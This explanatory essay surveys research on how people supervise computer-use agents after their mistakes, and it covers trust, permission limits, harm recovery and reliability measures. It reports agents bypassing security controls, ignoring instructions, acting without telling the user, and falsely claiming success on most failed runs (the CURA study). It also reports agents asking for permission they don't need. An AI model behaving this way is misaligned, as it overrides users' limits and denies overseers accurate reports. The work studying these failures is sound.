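People were least willing to delegate again after security circumvention, in which an agent bypasses or disables a safety control to get on with its task. Their willingness averaged 2.14 out of 5, about 0.9 lower than after the other failures. They also rated this failure the most serious, at 4.24, just ahead of exposing information, at 4.14. Seriousness ratings were much lower for an agent that wrongly says it lacks a tool (1.83), asks for permission it doesn't need (1.93) or stops before the job is done (2.35). These failures waste time but leave the user in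 control, so the ratings fit the students' complaint about the email.

### Why the worst failures seem hardest to notice

Across the 23 kinds of failure, people tended to expect the more serious ones to be harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). *Babysitting AI Agents* attributes this to how little of the agent's behaviour the user can see. A needless request for permission always appears on the screen, but a disabled security control may leave no visible sign, so the danger can continue until somebody finds it.

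The correlation between how serious a failure seems and how hard it is to notice may partly reflect which failures participants had experienced. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. Failures that few participants had experienced would therefore tend to be rated as more serious and harder to notice. Only 1 of the 14 people who rated exposure of information had experienced it, and only 5 of the 17 who rated security circumvention had. These counts may be too low, since people can't report failures they didn't notice.

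These explanations are compatible, and the survey can't show how much each contributes. It also measured how noticeable people expected failures to be. Researchers would have to plant failures, as they did with dark patterns, to find out how many people actually notice them.

People who had experienced a failure were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points, than those who only thought it plausible. The paper compares this to a known pattern in risky choices, in which people give more weight to a danger they have read about than to one they have experienced. But the survey recruited people who used agents very often, averaging 4.73 on a five-point frequency scale, so it was unlikely to include anyone who had given up after a bad failure. Those who had experienced a failure may also have had a mild version of it. The result therefore doesn't show that experiencing a failure makes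 people more trusting.

Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this kind. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, yet 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. People may therefore base their trust on a few memorable mistakes and overlook many others.

### Tighter limits on the next task

The experienced users in the survey proposed different remedies for different kinds of failure. They proposed changing an agent's permissions if it had overstepped its authority, and checking the work themselves if it had misreported what it did. Overall, people who had encountered a failure most often proposed better instructions, which made up 36 percent of their longer-term remedies.

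After discarding all of an agent's changes and redoing the fix by hand, one participant began spelling out the limits of each task and reviewing every change instead of relying on the agent's summary. Yet the participant called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. A survey that asked only about willingness to delegate would have shown almost no reaction, even though this person now supervised very differently.

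Instructions alone are a weak safeguard because agents sometimes ignore them. Ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common complaint in the Reddit posts, at 13 percent. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) studied people who build their own AI companions, with memory and access to tools, and compared the code of several such systems. It found that whether a limit holds depends on whether it is built into the software or only written in the prompt. The ten builders interviewed typically added enforced limits after a breakdown. One restricted an agent to read-only access after it had altered files. These builders mostly regarded their agents as romantic partners, so they may be more forgiving than someone who uses an agent to buy tickets.

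Users of web agents describe similar precautions. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 users and 221 Reddit posts about agents such as Operator. One user asked for flights on the 19th and 26th, but the agent selected the 18th and 27th. Another agent ordered two items without telling the user. A third clicked the button that stopped a long screen recording, and the user lost the footage.

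People responded by limiting what agents could access. One used a phone feature that supplies blank data in place of personal details. Others kept an agent on a second device, confined it to one folder or ran it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Some wanted agents to get a person's approval before every sensitive operation. The study can't show how common these precautions are or whether mistakes caused them. Many of the people quoted were worried about things that had not yet happened to them.

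Some of these limits create new problems. Withholding information can lead to another mistake, as when an agent that didn't have the user's address typed "example" into the address field. Frequent confirmations made some tasks so slow that people felt they might as well do them by hand.

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) staged an agent's mistakes, whereas interviews capture only the mistakes people remember. In their Wizard-of-Oz study, 20 employees of a large technology company typed commands to a web agent that was really a researcher in another room. Half used a holiday rental site and half used an online shop. The agent did one task correctly, got stuck in a loop on another and made a wrong selection on a third, such as the wrong dates for a stay. Other tasks involved an ambiguous request and either a payment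 or contact with customer service.

Many participants pressed the interrupt button when the agent went wrong, usually to give it a new command. But one said a button is "definitely not enough" for a user who isn't watching, and several wanted the agent to notify them of problems. Participants did not want to approve every action, though. One was happy for the agent to log in and add a payment method as long as it stopped before the final click. Another thought people would let it pay for pizza once it had worked a few times, but would hesitate over larger sums. A third wanted certain apps, such as the one holding health records, to be off limits for every task.

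The study by Cheng and colleagues had most of what the missing experiment needs, including a known success and known mistakes in the same session. However, they analysed what participants said and did, and reported no trust ratings from before and after each mistake. Participants also knew that the errands had no real consequences.

### Repairing the damage

Limiting what the agent can do on its next task doesn't fix a mistake it has already made. Participants in the Wizard-of-Oz study wanted to send the agent back to an earlier step without losing the rest of its work, and some wanted to see the options it hadn't chosen so they would know how far to go back. Going back works for a wrong page or filter, but a sent email or a completed payment has to be repaired another way.

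Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, call this harm recovery and treat it as a search for the best route from a harmful state to a safe one:

choose τ to maximise R(τ), provided that τ ends in a safe state

Here τ is the sequence of actions the agent takes to recover, and R is a score for how well those actions match what people want. In one test, an agent has posted a spreadsheet with sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It can delete the message, check who still has access, share the file in the right channel and tell the people concerned. If it only deleted the message, it would finish sooner but leave the accounting team without its file.

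To find out what people want, the researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of recovery plans and explain their choices. From the answers they drew eight qualities:

- how thoroughly the plan deals with the harm
- how closely it sticks to the core problem
- how likely it is to work
- how fast it is
- whether it stops the harm from happening again
- whether it avoids causing new harm
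- how well it communicates what happened
- whether it respects the user's choices

In a larger round, 230 people judged 1,130 pairs of plans. They tended to choose quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough or long-term ones. In scenarios about mental health support, communication and the user's choices mattered more.

People agreed with each other only slightly better than chance. On the 130 pairs that two people judged, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.15:

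κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.15 means that two people picked the same plan about 57 or 58 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real differences in values, but some raters may also have been careless, or the plans may have been hard to tell apart. Whatever the cause, an agent that repairs damage the way most people prefer will often disappoint the person it works for, so asking that person first seems sensible when there is time.

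The preferences were still consistent enough to be useful. The researchers trained a small model on the judgments and had it choose among ten recovery plans for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They estimated that people would prefer the resulting recovery to the unaided agent's 67 percent of the time.

A better repair may not restore trust. The raters were judging other people's hypothetical problems, and nobody asked them whether they would use the agent again. The robot experiment measured trust after an apology and found that the apology worked better when the robot was delivering things than when it was giving information. Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent regains its user's trust by canceling the wrong tickets and buying the right ones.

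### Giving up on the agent

Abandoning the agent is the least studied response to a mistake, and mistakes are only one reason people do it. Users in the study by Zhang and colleagues complained just as readily about speed and cost. One reported that an agent took more than two hours on a task that would have taken three minutes by hand. Another paid almost $3 for a simple request for a cat picture. These agents date from 2025 or earlier, and people may have less reason to abandon newer ones over speed.

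Some people stop using an agent only for certain tasks. One interviewee chose not to use one for sensitive business documents, which is closer to limiting the agent's use than to abandoning it.

Repeated failures may matter more than a single one. In the robot experiment, 90 percent of people were willing to give the robot another try after one failure, but only 63 percent were after two. Users might also give up on a web agent that fails twice, although retrying a ticket purchase might cost them money, unlike retrying a task with a laboratory robot.

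On the other hand, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of chatbot users, found that people kept using chatbots despite unreliable answers because what they felt the chatbot enabled them to do outweighed its errors. But the study looked at people who had already made chatbots part of their daily lives, so it missed those who had given up, as did the survey of 73 agent users. To count those people, researchers would have to recruit users before the mistake and stay in touch with them after they quit.

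## Does supervision match how reliable the agent is?

People's supervision seems to match an agent's reliability only loosely. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) showed people an agent's plans for six everyday tasks, and about 87 percent trusted a plan whether it was sound or flawed. The mismatch arises partly because people get poor evidence of how reliable an agent is.

### What a match would look like

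Supervision matches an agent's reliability when the person checks more often where errors are more likely or more serious. The rule for when an agent should ask also applies to checking, so a check is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the value of the time it takes. Suppose an error would waste $60 of museum tickets, and a check takes a dollar's worth of time and catches 54 percent of errors. The check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 3 percent (1 ÷ (0.54 × 60)). The user should therefore check an agent that fails 20 times in 100 but can reasonably skip the check for one that fails twice in 100. For $600 flights, the threshold drops to 0.3 percent, and both agents should be checked.

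An intervention rate can't show whether people behave this way, because it combines several things:

intervention rate = f × d + (1 − f) × u

Here f is the agent's failure rate, d is the share of failures the person catches, and u is the share of good runs in which the person steps in anyway. If an agent fails in 20 of 100 runs, someone who catches half the failures and never steps into a good run intervenes 10 times. Someone supervising a much better agent, which fails in only 2 of 100 runs, also intervenes 10 times if they catch both failures and step into eight good runs after changing their mind.

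The intervention rate can also fall while supervision stays the same, as may have happened among Anthropic's employees when Claude Code improved. If people always catch 54 percent of failures, and failures drop from 20 to 2 per 100 runs, interventions drop from about 11 to about 1.

Many interventions have little to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. People interrupted more often on complex tasks, as they should if those tasks fail more often. But this doesn't show that they watched complex tasks more closely, because watching every task equally closely would produce the same pattern.

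### Nine errors left, or one

In the Magentic-UI experiment, reviewers accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, or 46 percent. Suppose a user reviews every result from two agents, misses 46 percent of the failures and never rejects a correct result.

| Per 100 tasks | Agent that fails 20 times | Agent that fails twice |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| Failures that get through | 9.2 | 0.9 |
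| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 10% | 0.9% |
| Reviews needed to catch one failure | 9 | 93 |

The reviewer misses the same share of failures in both columns, but about nine errors remain with the weaker agent and one with the better agent. If nobody reviewed the better agent's work, only two errors would get through. To get the weaker agent's errors down to two, the reviewer could miss no more than 10 percent of its failures.

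Reviews with the standard Magentic-UI trace took 233 seconds on average. At that speed, catching one failure takes about 36 minutes of reviewing with the weaker agent and six hours with the better one. A person who stops checking a reliable agent's cheap purchases may have worked out that the checks aren't worth the time.

The miss rate also depends on the kind of error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of silent defects people caught ranged from 8 percent on one programming task to 75 percent on another. At those rates, people would miss between 5 and 18 of the weaker agent's 20 failures.

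How well people review can matter more than how capable the agent is. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases a company must send to human reviewers to reach a target level of reliability. It assumes the reviewers' success rate rather than measuring it. Lowering that rate from 90 to 80 percent raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. It also capped reliability at 77.5 percent for any policy that let the agent handle some cases alone.

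### Sound plans, flawed plans and equal trust

He and colleagues recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed results from the 248 who remained after exclusions such as failed attention checks. Their agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old in 2025. It wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action. The actions called functions in a simulation, so errors had no consequences outside the study. Participants earned an extra £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result.

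The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could approve or correct each action. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. The 63 people who could do neither all saw the same plans, which makes their trust easy to compare across tasks. After seeing each plan, they said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (1–5) | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
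|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79 and 94 percent while the agent's success ranged from 0 to 98 percent. The trust figures for the three flawed plans are derived from the paper's calibration scores, which count distrust of a flawed plan as correct. When the other group that couldn't edit plans is included, people trusted sound and flawed plans equally often.

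The currency plan shows how a wrong plan can look right. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan included both but put them in the same main step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. A tutorial had explained this rule, but a reader who compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing. He and colleagues think the plans' clear, logical structure made them convincing. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

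The Japan plan had the opposite problem. It was sound, but the agent then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The scoring counted people who distrusted this plan as miscalibrated, even though they were usually right about the outcome.

Seeing the run helped somewhat. Only 11 percent of the group had distrusted the currency plan, but 48 percent distrusted the result. The other 52 percent trusted the result, although it was wrong every time.

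Giving people more control did little to improve either the results or the calibration of their trust:

| | No involvement | Approved actions | Edited plans | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average plan rating (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the result | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |

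Supervision helped on some tasks, though the averages don't show it. When people could edit plans, 10 to 13 percent of currency runs succeeded, compared with none when they couldn't. Approving actions raised success on the Japan trip from 6 to 23 percent. But editing also made sound plans worse. When people had no control over the actions, those who edited the alarm plan got 75 percent of alarms right, compared with 95 percent for those who left it unchanged. Ratings of the three sound plans fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points after editing.

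People did intervene, but often in the wrong places. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, yet most currency runs still failed. Taking part in either stage also lowered people's confidence in that stage, and taking part in both was more mentally demanding.

On average, people were no more suspicious of the flawed plans, even though those plans were for the three tasks that people in a pilot study considered riskiest. Individuals who saw more risk in a task did trust its plan less (a correlation of −0.29), but trust was barely correlated with plan quality (0.06). People seem to have responded more to how dangerous a task felt than to whether the plan would work.

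### An agent that nearly always reports success

A user who has no good way to judge the plan might rely on the agent's final report. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such reports are on OSWorld, a benchmark of automatically scored desktop tasks. Its agent, built on Qwen3.7-plus, scored 82.9, well above the human reference of 72.4. Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0 by August 2026. These scores include partial credit. The Qwen agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks, so it failed about as often as the weaker agent in the example above.

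The agent ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. It had an option to declare failure but never used it in roughly 9,100 calls to the model. A separate check before the work began correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks.

Overall, 80.3 percent of runs succeeded. Among runs that ended with a claim of success, 80.7 percent did, so the claim gave the user almost no information about whether a run had succeeded.

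The agent's reasoning during the run was more revealing. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." Phrases suggesting confusion or a change of approach appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones, so 31 percent of runs containing such a phrase failed, compared with 7 percent of the rest. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, which gave the phrases more chances to appear. Even so, someone with time to review only some of the runs would do better starting with those that contain these phrases than choosing at random.

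Kumar and colleagues built an alarm from signs like these. At each step t, the monitor combines signals such as repeated screens, long outputs and changes of approach into a risk score Sₜ, and adds it to a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when a series of strange steps pushes the total over a threshold. The effect of a single strange step on the total soon fades. At one setting, the alarm caught 42.3 percent of failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the run, and also went off in 6.6 percent of successful runs.

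The share of such alarms that are real depends on how often the agent fails. With an agent that fails 20 times in 100, about 62 percent of alarms would be real. If the alarm worked equally well on an agent that fails twice in 100, only about 12 percent would be real. People could then learn to ignore the alarm because it would usually be false.

The alarm would be of limited use to someone supervising a web agent. It caught 61 percent of failures on tasks involving several applications, but only 22 percent on browser tasks and none on media-player or document tasks. In the failed runs it missed, the agent tended to finish quickly and make a wrong claim with confidence. Nobody supervised the agent in these tests, so the results don't show how users would respond to the warnings.

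### What a ranking leaves out

Public rankings are another source of evidence, but many measure something other than how often an agent will fail its user. For *Computer Agent Arena* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues collected tasks from users. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical virtual computers. The user watched recordings of both, chose the better agent and said whether each had done the task correctly. After filtering, 2,201 votes from 1,058 users remained, covering 12 agents, mostly from 2025.

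They converted the votes into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. An agent with a lead of D points should win a comparison with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first, 27 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That lead implies that users would prefer Sonnet 4 to 3.7 Sonnet about 54 percent of the time. But users judged only 52 percent of Sonnet 4's attempts correct, so ranking first did not mean it was reliable.

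Agents also ranked in a different order in the arena than on established benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked above Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 in the arena but below both on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two benchmarks for web agents. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, succeeded on 60.1 percent of tasks in a version of OSWorld, but users judged only 41.8 percent of its arena attempts correct. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the users' requests, which averaged about 17 words and often left out details the agent needed.

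Votes don't measure reliability directly either. Correctness influenced them most, but users also rewarded partial progress and recovery from mistakes. Agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Operator ranked above CoAct-1 even though a smaller share of its attempts were correct, but CoAct-1 had only 110 votes. The correctness figures also came from users, who may have missed errors.

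Zhou and colleagues warn that people's willingness to check an agent's work depends on its perceived reliability as well as its actual reliability. They cite earlier research in which flattering descriptions of a system's performance encouraged people to overuse it, even when this made the results worse. A high benchmark score could have the same effect.

### Average success, consistency and predictability

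Even an accurate success rate leaves out much of what a supervisor needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency and predictability separately from success rate. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, and predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail. The paper also measures robustness to changes in wording or software, and how severely the agent breaks rules.

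For a task that an agent completes with probability p, their measure of consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. Imagine an agent that always succeeds at eight errands and always fails at two others. It has a success rate of 80 percent and a consistency of 1. Another agent completes each of the ten errands 80 percent of the time. Its success rate is the same, but its consistency is only (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A user can learn which two errands to keep away from the consistent agent. With the inconsistent one, any errand may fail, however often it has worked before.

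Predictability has two parts, calibration and what the researchers call discrimination. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80 percent confidence, it succeeds 80 percent of the time. Discrimination means that the agent's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reports 80 percent before every result can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check.

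Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from GAIA and τ-bench, a customer service simulation. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, and even the newest models often succeeded at a task on one run and failed it on another. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. So newer agents may be better at estimating how often they fail without being better at identifying which attempts fail. These agents used software tools rather than operating a desktop, and other designs might behave differently.

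Computer-use agents are inconsistent too. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran OSWorld tasks repeatedly and found that an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail it the next time. They examined three possible causes: randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's approach.

Two agents with nearly the same success rate can need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from the READY work in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of cases from the first system and 29.6 percent from the second, presumably because the second system's failures were easier to pick out.

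Inconsistency also makes a user's own experience a weak guide to an agent's reliability. Suppose a user thinks an agent is equally likely to have a failure rate of 20 percent or 2 percent, and then sees it succeed on ten errands in a row. The chance that it has the lower rate rises from 50 to 88 percent. But if the user misses 46 percent of failures, ten apparent successes raise the chance to only 74 percent. A user who doesn't allow for missed failures will become too confident in the agent, even if they count its successes carefully.

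### Do people check more when the AI is wrong?

No published study appears to have given people the same computer-use agent at several levels of reliability and recorded how much they checked its work. The CowPilot test with a strong and a weak model came close, but its three users were the researchers.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured checking directly, but it studied a language model's answers rather than an agent's actions. It compared how people checked right and wrong answers when the model's uncertainty was shown in different ways. When no uncertainty was shown, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. When uncertainty was shown for the answer as a whole, people reported searching the internet for 51 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones. When it was marked on the relations within an answer, people averaged 0.34 searches for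 wrong answers and 0.16 for right ones. Marking it on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) made no significant difference.

People can apparently focus their checking on errors if they get a usable signal. But the effect was modest, and with the first of these displays, people still didn't do an internet search for nearly half of the wrong answers.

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) planted errors in an AI's answers to questions about seven video clips. The 56 participants, mostly computer science students, each judged the answers. After each one, they said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task fully.

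The thirteen participants in groups that saw deliberate errors had about one-sixth the other participants' odds of choosing a higher level of delegation. This is the expected direction, but the groups were small and assignment was not purely random. The choices also had no consequences, and nobody recorded whether people would really have checked.

Trust and intended checking were only partly linked. When participants gave one of the two highest trust ratings, they still chose to verify or reject the AI's help 79 percent of the time. Their odds of choosing more delegation also rose by about 22 percent with each task, or about 3.3-fold from the first task to the seventh, while trust showed no similar rise. Participants may have been learning, or getting tired of the idea of checking.

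### Delegating broadly and recovering in time

Chiatti and colleagues argue that how much a person hands over is a poor measure of how well they supervise. They propose recording each task as a trace with three parts:

D = ⟨s, o, r⟩

where s is the scope of what the person delegates, o is the checking they do afterwards, and r is whether they regain control when something goes wrong. Someone might give an agent the whole museum errand, read the ticket when it arrives, notice the wrong Saturday and exchange it. Another person might let the agent choose only the date, then pay without reading it. The second person delegates less and supervises worse.

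This is a reasonable argument against treating every unwatched run as neglect. It also suggests a more useful comparison between agents, based on the errors that remain after people have had a chance to fix them:

remaining errors = f × (1 − d × r)

Here f and d are again the failure rate and the share of failures caught, and r is now the share of caught failures that the person can undo. With the agent that fails 20 times in 100 and a user who catches 54 percent of failures, about nine failures remain if the user can undo every one they catch, and about 15 if they can undo only half. Nobody has yet tested the framework on people using agents.

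Most individual actions seem to be reversible. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But almost half of all the actions classified were software work, which is often easy to undo. The percentage also understates the risk to a whole task, since buying a museum ticket may take a dozen harmless clicks followed by a payment the museum won't refund.
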